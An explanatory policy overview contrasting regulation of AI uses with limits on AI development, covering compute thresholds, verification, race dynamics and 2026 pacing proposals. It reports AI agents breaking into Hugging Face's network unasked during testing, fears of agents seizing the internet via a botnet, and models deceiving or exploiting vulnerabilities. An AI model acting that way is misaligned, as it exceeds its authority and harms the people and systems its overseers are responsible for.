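# Regulating AI by permitted use versus regulating the development race

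## What it means to regulate a use, and what it means to regulate development

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) covers both what people do with AI systems and the work of building them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. The press calls them all "AI legislation", though they can have little in common. A ban on deceptive campaign videos governs an act that somebody commits with a finished tool, while a law that makes the developer of a chatbot report accidents governs the firm that makes the tool.

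*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the key debate in policy on the most advanced AI as whether governments should regulate the technology or its uses. Supporters of regulating uses say this leaves developers free to experiment without licences. Supporters of regulating models reply that their approach puts the burden on developers and lets everyone else use the technology as they see fit. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) also treats domestic use and frontier development as separate things to regulate.

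### The stages of an AI system's life

The argument is mostly about general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks because they have learned from very large and varied data. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars and describes the stages of development.

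To develop an AI model, developers first buy or rent specialised chips, and workers collect text, images and other material and filter out duplicates and harmful content. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs the data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers, and alternate this with testing until the model meets their specification.

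The developer may now use the model inside the company, before releasing it or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. A released model can be closed-weight or open-weight. Customers of a closed-weight model send requests to computers that the developer or its partners control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run and alter the model. Other businesses then build products on the model that the public uses, while the developer collects feedback and issues updates. Inference is the calculation performed each time someone uses the trained model.

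These stages overlap, and one company can be active at several of them. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that Google rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and sells applications.

### Five kinds of rule

The table sorts rules by what they govern, a scheme devised for this reference. Other writers classify them differently. Curl and Rozenshtein sort by actor, from chip makers to end users, while Ball and Ramakrishnan sort by whether a model, a use or a company triggers the law.

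| Kind of rule | Definition | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Use rule | Permits, conditions or forbids an act done with a technology, whoever built it | Use by others; also a developer's own use |
| Purpose rule | Permits making or holding something for some purposes and forbids it for others | From training onwards, for as long as anyone holds the model |
| Access rule | Settles who may obtain a capability, and on what conditions | Chiefly release |
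| Developer duty | Obliges the organisation that builds AI to test, secure or report, for example, and sets no cap on capability | Training, testing, internal deployment, release and the monitoring that follows |
| Development limit | Caps, pauses or licenses the building of more capable AI, or the inputs needed to build it | Chips, data and training |

Some measures are hard to classify. A licence requirement for exporting AI chips resembles an access rule because it determines who may buy them, but it counts here as a development limit because it restricts an input to building AI. A statute can also combine different kinds of rules. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that the Act started with systems that have a specific intended purpose and gained a section on models only after ChatGPT appeared.

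### One model under all five

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner never intended, such as read private files. Suppose a company trains a model that finds vulnerabilities much faster than human specialists do. A bank's engineers could use it to find and repair vulnerabilities in the bank's programs, but a thief could use it to find the same ones and break in.

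The supposition is close to reality. General-purpose AI can identify vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Sexton (2026) reports in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that by the spring of 2026 the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI had models so effective at both attack and defence that they were limiting access to selected organisations, to speed up repairs.

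A use rule would forbid breaking into somebody else's system. It applies to everyone but places no extra duties on the company that trained the model. Investigators use server logs and stolen files to identify the offender. This saves effort because they may never need to know which model the offender used. But the evidence usually appears after the break-in, and Curl and Rozenshtein list foreign adversaries and anonymous offenders among those whom ordinary legal enforcement struggles to reach.

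Under a purpose rule, the company could build and keep the model for defence but not for attack. The rule would apply to anyone who makes or holds a copy. Inspection is awkward because the weights are the same file in either case, so an inspector would have to look for signs of intent outside the model. These include whose software the staff examine, whether the owners agreed, and whether the staff report flaws to the software's maker or store working attack code. A competent attacker can make most of this evidence look innocent, and a legitimate security firm also writes attack code to test defences.

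An access rule would keep the model from everyone outside an approved group, such as banks and power companies with vetted staff. Both the supplier and the approved customers must obey it, and the customers may not pass the capability on. The inspector reads customer files, identity checks and account logs, and examines how well the supplier guards the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI imposed similar restrictions on themselves. A government could impose them through export controls, which could be justifiable for a model with strong offensive cyber capability, according to a commentary in Lawfare, though it treats the American controls on chips as a cautionary tale. An access rule works only while the supplier controls the model, because there is no customer list to inspect if the company publishes the weights.

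A developer duty lets the company train the model, and a better one next year. Before release, the company would have to measure how well the model finds and exploits flaws, protect the weights against theft, and report serious incidents. The duty falls on the developer alone and leaves open who may have the finished capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) finds this gap both in the companies' own safety frameworks and in the legal thresholds. To check compliance, an inspector needs to see inside the firm. Curl and Rozenshtein note that it is easy to verify whether a developer has submitted a model for review, and much harder to tell whether its internal practice matches its public commitments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) records that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before deployment by agreement with developers, without a statutory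 mandate.

A development limit might forbid any training run above a certain size, or any such run without a licence, without mentioning software flaws. The theory is that dangerous skills arrive together with general capability. Developers must obey the limit, and in most designs chip makers and data-centre owners have obligations too. A development limit is the bluntest of the five. In Curl and Rozenshtein's example, a restriction on chips constrains medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons work.

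It also requires the most from inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of proposals for international agreements, divides the task into monitoring known sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. At a known site, inspectors would have physical access to the chips, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. They could also rerun a declared job to check whether it was what the operator claimed. Koopmanschap and Barten think this part is technically feasible, but they worry more about hidden chips. Using public sources and looking only for large facilities, the research group Epoch AI located sites that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A determined inspectorate would find many more, but sites become harder to tell from ordinary buildings as the amount of hardware needed for a violation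 falls.

### Why laws count calculation

A rule on development has to specify which models it covers. Capability is the obvious criterion, but it is hard to write into a statute because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until someone has built and tested it. Most laws therefore start from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Sexton compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

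The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. For example, 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the threshold in the EU AI Act (10²⁵) and below the one in the California and New York statutes (10²⁶).

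Compute serves as a proxy for capability because models have improved predictably as developers used more of it in training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives this reason and several practical ones, which Curl and Rozenshtein explain. Regulators can measure compute and restrict access to it, since a chip fully occupied by one user is unavailable to another, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. Large training runs need data centres that use a lot of power, and some of these centres are visible from space. The supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading factories use. Compute also lets regulators act early. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute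 Governance* (2025) proposes using it to set the point at which development must pause, while acknowledging that it is an indirect measure of risk.

Training compute is a worse proxy than it was a few years ago. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when given more computing power at the time of use. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP line that California was then considering. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts at inference, and finds no legal threshold that counts inference. The flaw-finding model could well be similarly small, good with code, and under the line.

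Counting training compute is also less straightforward than adding up a total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to produce artificial training data, or the compute lost when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. Developers report their own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no independent technical check on them in the EU, the United States or Britain. The measure still identifies the largest training projects, which is the main requirement for a development limit, but it is a poor guide to whether a model has any particular dangerous skill.

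### Two races

A development race is a competition in which each side speeds up or cuts precautions because it fears a rival will reach the goal first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) sees two under way, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. The two need to be treated separately because a country's laws mostly apply only within its borders.

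Suppose Congress made every American developer test its models for two months before release. All of them would face the same delay, so none would fall behind a domestic competitor by complying, and the pressure to skimp on tests would ease. A Chinese developer releasing its models in China would face no delay. A treaty, by contrast, binds governments, and it affects companies only when each government turns it into domestic law. It also requires verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the rules, and no court can compel either the United States or China to comply.

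Use rules avoid part of this difficulty. A hospital in Ohio that runs a Chinese open-weight model must follow the same medical law as one that runs an American model, so a use rule gives the foreign product no advantage in that market. But the rule cannot control how a foreign army uses its own systems.

Governments often let the race between states decide what they do about the race between companies. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that dismantling oversight makes a country safer by helping it win at AI, a belief he thinks is mistaken. American policy has leaned toward this belief. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's safety reporting requirements as one of his first acts in office, and months later the White House published an action plan titled "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount these events in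 *The AI Race Isn’t Real* and deny that the rivalry with China is a race at all. Ferguson takes the danger seriously but concludes that companies would have less reason to behave ruthlessly if the superpowers agreed on arms control for AI.

Koonin doesn't expect such an agreement to hold. He assumes that many actors will keep building capable systems, and asks "what governance approaches can actually shape outcomes at the margin". His opponents doubt that anything applied so late will be enough. The dispute is therefore over whether rules on use can be sufficient if development cannot be restrained.

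## The case for regulating uses and leaving development free

Supporters of use rules argue that a government can police what people do with AI inside its borders but cannot stop more capable AI from appearing somewhere in the world. Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, develops this argument in a June 2026 working paper for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. He accepts rules on domestic use and considers them feasible. The EU AI Act, state laws and agency guidance already cover hiring, lending, diagnosis and policing. He objects that people who want to restrain development use these rules to make their own proposals seem credible, when a government's ability to fine a bank for a biased credit model does not show that it can hold back a laboratory in another country.

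### Verification and self-interest

Koonin's first premise is that nobody can verify a limit on AI development. Satellites and seismometers can detect the enrichment plants, reactors and test sites that nuclear weapons programmes need, and inspectors can count the materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency depends on these physical traces. Biological weapons leave fainter ones, such as a campaign to vaccinate the attacker's own population. He argues that AI leaves none. A data centre that trains a model looks like one that forecasts the weather, the methods are in published papers, and anyone can copy the weights in seconds. He writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". Advocates of development limits contest the premise because this is truer of small models than of frontier ones.

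The next premise is that states abandon agreements when compliance becomes burdensome. Koonin cites the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements, which governments signed before withdrawing, quietly revising their targets, or reporting compliance while emissions rose. He explains that the costs of cutting emissions fall immediately on identifiable groups, while the benefits are distant and shared with countries that do nothing. He expects an AI agreement to be even harder to sustain, because a state that holds back gives up military power as well as income. Open societies would also comply visibly while closed ones could cheat, so the agreement would restrain only the rivals of the states that worry him most.

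The climate example shows that governments missed their targets, but it doesn't show that the agreements had no effect. Emissions can rise even when an agreement slows the rise, so showing that there was no effect would require an estimate of what emissions would have been without any agreement. Koonin doesn't offer one.

His examples are better evidence that arms control slowed the spread of weapons than that it failed. He writes that nuclear nonproliferation "succeeded in slowing but not preventing proliferation". He says Iraq, Libya and North Korea evaded inspectors for a time, but only North Korea went on to build a bomb. He counts violations of the chemical weapons treaty as evidence that states defect, but later recommends the same treaty as a model, calling it "imperfect and partially violated, but not nothing". By that standard, a limit on AI development would have some value even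 if it were partially violated.

A limit on development that eventually breaks down could still be worthwhile if governments would use five extra years to secure power grids and hospitals. But if a single forbidden model could cause a catastrophe, the limit would only postpone it. A limit that the United States adopted alone would not delay development by five years. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* estimates that China's best models are only months behind and predicts that Chinese developers will match the most advanced American ones within a year at most. A limit that China also kept could provide more time, but Koonin thinks that kind of agreement is impossible.

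His better argument is about enforcement. He says nonproliferation worked where the United States and its allies put sustained pressure on particular states. No outside power could put that pressure on both the United States and China, so an agreement between them would hold only if each valued the other's restraint.

Some heads of AI companies say they would welcome a coordinated slowdown. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also preferred a slower pace but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Company heads cannot commit governments, and they risk little by saying this. But if governments came to share this view,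 the obstacle would be doubt about whether the other side would comply, rather than what each side would lose by holding back. Much of the self-interest premise would then reduce to the verification premise.

### Who would oppose restraint

Koonin's remaining premise is that no administration could hold out indefinitely against domestic opposition to restraint on AI. Nuclear restraint required most states to forgo a weapon they might never have built, whereas restraint on AI would require them to forgo better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields. Doctors, farmers and programmers would object, he argues. He recognises a backlash against AI over jobs, bias and surveillance, but says it is aimed overwhelmingly at how people use AI.

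One weakness is that the benefits he describes as "arriving now" come from existing systems, which a cap on more capable models would leave in place. A radiologist would keep today's software and lose an improvement of unknown size. That loss could become large over the years, but it is diffuse and in the future, and in Koonin's account of climate policy, diffuse future interests lose to concentrated present ones. By that reasoning, the effective opposition to a cap would come from AI companies and their investors rather than from oncologists. They may well be strong enough to defeat it, but they are a narrower and less sympathetic coalition than the one he describes.

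The politics have also changed since June. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a federal ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the smartest humans, and the British MP Alex Sobel has proposed similar legislation. *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026) describes and opposes both proposals. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei now wants the law to set a "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI, and that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally. These proposals concern development itself. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* lists President Trump, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among the opponents of a broad slowdown. Koonin may still be right about who wins, but his paper didn't anticipate the organised support for restraint that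 now exists.

An American restriction from the same month as his paper provides a small test of the prediction that restraint does not last. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department invoked export controls on national security grounds, so that Anthropic had to cut customers off from its latest models. The department lifted its ban on one of them, Fable, on 30 June, after about two weeks, which fits the prediction. However, according to Mint, Anthropic had first changed the model's safety protections, so the government did gain something from the ban. The order also governed access to a finished model and left Anthropic free to train the next one.

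### What Koonin recommends

Koonin does not think use rules are enough. He would require frontier developers operating in the United States to keep detailed records of what their models can do, of safety evaluations and incidents, and of what their own testers found when trying to make the models misbehave. A designated government body could read these records in confidence and require changes before a problem became a public crisis. In the terms used here, this is a developer duty, which he prefers to approval before release because he doubts any test could cover so many risks and uses.

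Koonin criticises a plan to supervise AI companies like banks because a laboratory that found supervision intolerable could relocate or publish its model. His own proposal is open to the same objection, since a laboratory that disliked his inspectors could also do either. The duty would have to stay light enough that leaving wasn't worthwhile, which limits how often the government could demand expensive changes. Koonin also admits in a footnote that record-keeping rules can decay into "compliance theater".

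The rest of the domestic agenda prepares for capable AI instead of preventing it. The government would harden critical infrastructure, learn to detect and counter hostile AI systems, and protect model weights from theft. It would fund interpretability research, which studies what a model has learned and how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. It would also treat American leadership as a goal in itself. If someone is going to build these systems, Koonin would rather it be companies exposed to courts, journalists and elections.

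He would seek narrow international agreements on lethal weapons that operate without meaningful human control, on AI that helps design biological or chemical weapons, and on AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders order or withhold a nuclear strike. He says that in such cases verification is easier, the harms are severe, and there are few beneficial uses. The three cases he proposes meet these conditions to very different degrees.

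States have little self-interest in limiting autonomous weapons. Koonin himself lists autonomous systems among the military advantages that would tempt states to defect from a general agreement, and an army that expects to win by removing the human operator would face the same temptation under a narrow agreement on their use. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance, because they can't tell from the outside of a drone whether a person approves its targets.

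AI-designed pathogens and poisons are a better candidate because most states have little to gain from them. But software that looks for toxic molecules does much the same work as software that looks for medicines, and Koonin has already said that AI development gives inspectors "no sequence to flag". He has in mind a check at a later, physical step, when a supplier screens an order for synthetic DNA. He also warns that AI is weakening this check because it can be used to design sequences that the screening databases may not recognise.

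An agreement not to attack nuclear command systems is the most promising limit on use. Each nuclear power has reason to fear a rival that believes its own forces are about to be disabled, and banning such attacks would sacrifice no civilian benefit. But compliance is hard to verify because states prepare cyberattacks in secret.

The narrow agreements escape Koonin's objections mainly because they require parties to give up less, and only to a small extent because violations are easier to detect. If a pact on nuclear command is worth having with so little verification, weak verification alone is not enough reason to reject a pact on development. The case against a development pact must then rest on how much the parties would have to give up and how much they would gain by cheating.

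### The domestic argument

An older version of the view, unrelated to China or treaties, holds that development is the wrong thing to regulate even where a government could do it. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made this case to senators in December 2023 in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He compared AI to the electric motor. Engineers can put a motor in a blender, a car or a weapon, so he argued for regulating those products rather than the motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could drive machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. He therefore rejected using training compute to decide which models are risky.

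The comparison suits a model that another firm builds into a medical device, but it fits a chatbot less well. Ng says that AI is a technology while it is being tested in a data centre and becomes an application when engineers build software for a particular purpose. A general-purpose assistant is released to the public without a particular purpose, and the same customer can ask it about chest pain and computer code.

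Ng deals with this partly by sorting applications into tiers based on what they do and how many people they reach. A company whose chatbot has 100 million users would have more obligations than a research project with 100. He also asks Congress to make large platforms disclose information to agencies, academics and journalists. Like Koonin, he ends up placing some duties on particular companies.

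Ng and Koonin differ in how much they fear AI. Ng illustrates the risk of human extinction by multiplying three guesses. He puts the chance that a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity below 1 in 1,000, the chance that other systems fail to expose or stop it below 1 in 100, and the chance that it obtains the means below 1 in 100. The product is 1 in 10 million over a century. He calls the calculation hypothetical, and it is fragile because each guess must assume that the earlier steps have already happened. If developers train their systems in similar ways, the other systems may share the first one's flaw, and the second figure could be far higher than 1 in 100. In September 2026 Ng was still dismissing extinction fears, according to Asianet Newsable, though he accepted that AI poses cybersecurity threats. Koonin needs no such estimate because he argues that limits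 won't work. Evidence that frontier AI is dangerous therefore undermines Ng's case for leaving development alone but barely affects Koonin's.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of large models liable for certain harms. Ng objected in Time that a provider cannot determine what its customers will do, any more than a motor manufacturer can guarantee that nobody will use its motors to build a bomb.

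"Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use", published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in February 2026, combines risk tiers with a free-speech argument. Under a tiered scheme, obligations grow with the harm a use could do, so software that decides on loans carries more obligations than software that corrects spelling. The free-speech argument comes from American constitutional law. If a model's code and weights count as expression, requiring a licence to publish them resembles requiring a licence to print, whereas a ban on fraud raises no such problem. This argument is a serious obstacle to restrictions on open-weight models, but it has much less force against a duty to test a model that stays on the company's own computers, or against a limit on chips.

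Britain has tried to regulate AI by its uses. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, recount that in July 2022 the government asked existing regulators to supervise AI within their own sectors, because "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". ChatGPT appeared four months later. A white paper of March 2023 kept the principle and called specific action on the models behind such chatbots premature. Critics in Parliament replied that sectoral regulators would leave development with no regulator at all. By February 2024 the government expected every country eventually to want mandatory rules on the design and development of highly capable general-purpose systems, although it proposed none itself. The next government promised to fill this gap but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues were writing. The earlier government changed its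 mind because it worried about future models, not because sectoral regulators had failed to prevent an accident. The change is still significant because that government had strongly favoured regulating uses and came to believe it would not be enough.

### Too many uses to list

Critics say that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. Jeremie Harris, of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that no one can count the applications of ChatGPT, which might be in health care one day and space exploration the next. He called regulation by use a "losing game of whac-a-mole", but only for the more extreme risks (transcript on openparliament.ca).

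A law against an ordinary harm such as fraud doesn't have to list the tools someone might use to commit it. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies and so has a stake in the outcome, compares AI to a hammer, since the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but doesn't dictate how manufacturers make hammers. Rules that apply before any harm occurs are harder to write this way, because a regulator who wants a hospital or a lender to take precautions has to say which uses require them.

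*A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (Smith, 2026) quotes European Commission guidance on which systems count as high-risk under the AI Act. If a provider presents a system as suitable for a general range of purposes and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones, the Commission will treat those as part of the system's intended purpose. The provider then has to rule out high-risk uses, so the regulator no longer has to foresee each product. The drawback is that a rule about uses starts to operate as a rule about general-purpose products.

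Anyone who wants to test models before release faces the same difficulty. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that the tester would have to foresee every tool a system might use, including tools that do not yet exist, and every context it might operate in. It recommends continuous evaluation in the real world instead. The variety of uses is therefore a problem for any rule that depends on prediction, whether it applies to the hospital or the developer.

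### Burdening the many to reach the few

Use rules can also be more burdensome than they appear. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, supports prosecuting people who use AI for fraud and other crimes, but objects to rules that require paperwork before anyone has done harm, such as the impact assessments in Colorado's AI law and the EU AI Act. These rules apply to firms throughout the economy, most of which had no part in building the model and already face liability if they injure someone, whereas frontier developers are few and easy for regulators to find.

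A government can avoid this burden by punishing offences only after they happen, but it may then act too late. Ball imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under a pure use rule, the police would have to respond to each one at the taxpayer's expense, while the developer might have no duty to make further frauds harder. He thinks law enforcement should remain the main response to AI-enabled crime, but that the developer should also have to prevent what it can.

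### How far existing law reaches

Supporters of use rules usually reply that existing law already covers most harmful acts. Raus says that if an AI system commits fraud, hacks a network or steals intellectual property, the government should enforce existing laws and fill any gaps with narrow rules. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine and still governs how AI tools handle patients' data. Use rules have a real advantage here because courts and regulators know how to apply them and Congress need not define AI first.

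But the gaps in existing law are larger than the reply suggests. HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and generally does not protect someone who describes her symptoms to a consumer chatbot. In Time, Ng himself cited a Senate bill on sexual deepfakes and federal action against fake reviews as examples of good regulation, and both responded to problems that older rules had not contained. Congress has since passed the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent. A legal scholar writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* considers such measures crucial but insufficient, because they do not connect people's rights with the duties of institutions across different AI technologies. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the reliance on laws written for other purposes and industries "regulatory debt", by analogy with hasty patches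 that make software harder to change later.

Regulating uses also requires deciding whom to prosecute. Raus writes of an AI system committing fraud, but courts punish people and companies, and fraud ordinarily requires someone who meant to deceive. If a customer directs the system to cheat, the customer is the obvious person to prosecute. But an agent may break into a network that nobody told it to attack, as OpenAI's models did to the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing in July 2026. In such a case there may be no user, which leaves only the developer to hold responsible.

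## The case for limiting development itself

Rules on use barely apply to an incident that involves no user, like the one at Hugging Face. Supporters of development limits expect such incidents to become more common and more serious. They argue that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous to possess, whatever its owner intends, because it may act in ways nobody requested and thieves may copy it. Competition also leads every developer to take fewer precautions than it would without rivals. A company that slows down alone falls behind, so only a limit that binds all developers relieves this pressure.

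Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for wanting a slower pace. First, he believes that progress has sped up drastically since the summer because AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second reason is the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offers no calculation for this timeframe.

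The companies' position resembles a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. One market-leading developer, quoted in Lawfare, expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if its closest rivals verifiably did the same.

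### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this competition. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

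A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

With two teams and e and µ both equal to 1, a team that drops all precautions gains as much as the whole distance between the weakest and strongest possible teams. Neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both start with complete safety, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01, and a win is worth 1. It also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts its precautions, and its rival does the same. They stop at s = 0.5, where a win is worth half as much and the gain from a further cut equals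 the loss. With n teams, they stop at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

Each team still wins half the time, as it did when both were careful, but the risk of disaster has risen from 0 to 50%. A team that restored its precautions alone would mainly raise the other's chance of winning. An enforceable agreement to maintain complete safety would double each team's expected gain from the race without changing its chance of winning.

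The table shows the risk of disaster in other cases, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 1.

| What the teams know | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Everybody's capability | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. Lower enmity reduces the risk because beating a rival matters less. When everyone can see everyone's capability, the leader only needs to be fast enough that the second-place team stops trying to overtake it. At full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. In a version of the model where each team knows only its own capability, only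 the weaker teams take risks. If capability matters much more than risk-taking, those teams rarely win, so adding teams can lower the danger.

None of these percentages is a forecast, since nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry. The model covers a single race that ends with the first success, whereas real developers release new models every few months and can learn from accidents in between. OpenAI, for example, paused training after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. Real developers also disagree about how dangerous a shortcut is, unlike the teams in the model. That may make the race more dangerous, because the most optimistic developer will take the most shortcuts and be the most likely to win.

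The model supports a shared safety standard better than a cap on capability. A binding minimum level of precautions would solve the problem and leave the teams free to build whatever they could. Supporters of a development limit must also argue that nobody yet knows which precautions would be enough, or that inspectors can count chips but can't measure how careful a team is. Amodei makes the first argument. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because AI models at the time were too weak to deceive anyone or attack a network, so researchers could not study those faults. Now they can, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

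### What the 2026 proposals would limit

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, calls on the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). It would not stop any development for now. More than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed it, including senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The limited request probably explains some of this support, since people can agree to develop ways to slow AI while disagreeing about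 when to use them. The think tank IFP has since recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

Amodei's September essay goes further, proposing three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Only the last two steps limit development, since the first is a duty placed on developers. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but it cannot carry out the second alone. Competitors that agree to slow down may also be breaking competition law, and the commentary in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about this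 already discourages them from cooperating on safety. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination will need government support.

Amodei proposed a law in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. A company that built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. The agency could also block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety, though he suggests no values for the thresholds.

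The law would exempt smaller companies and let frontier companies keep training and selling models. Frontier companies could also use AI to assist their researchers, because Amodei objects mainly to AI that builds its successor without human involvement. The waiting period would delay a company's progress by less than 90 days, since its engineers could keep working with the previous model. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

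According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would combine the slower pace with tighter restrictions on chips for China and action against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. The race model partly supports this combination, because a leader with a large lead can be careful without falling behind. The combination would also suit Anthropic commercially, since a speed limit on every frontier company tends to preserve their current order and export controls hold back their Chinese competitors. That is a reason to want independent evidence for his claims about the danger, though it doesn't make them false. Anthropic has also made some sacrifice itself by postponing the initial training of its next model for at least six weeks, according to Diario TI.

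Ferguson considers the American lead a danger in itself. He compares the present to 1945–1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He fears that China might move against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, before an American cyberattack could disable China's systems. He therefore wants détente, an easing of hostility between the two powers, built on AI arms control. In the race model, this would amount to lowering enmity.

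Under the domestic part of Ferguson's plan, the AI companies would make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. This is an access rule, since they could still train those models and use them internally. Internationally, the United States and China would stop other countries and groups from acquiring models at the level of Mythos, the Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, while keeping their own. Ferguson also argues for an arms control agreement between the two countries, but he doesn't specify which AI systems it would cap or how either side would check the other's compliance.

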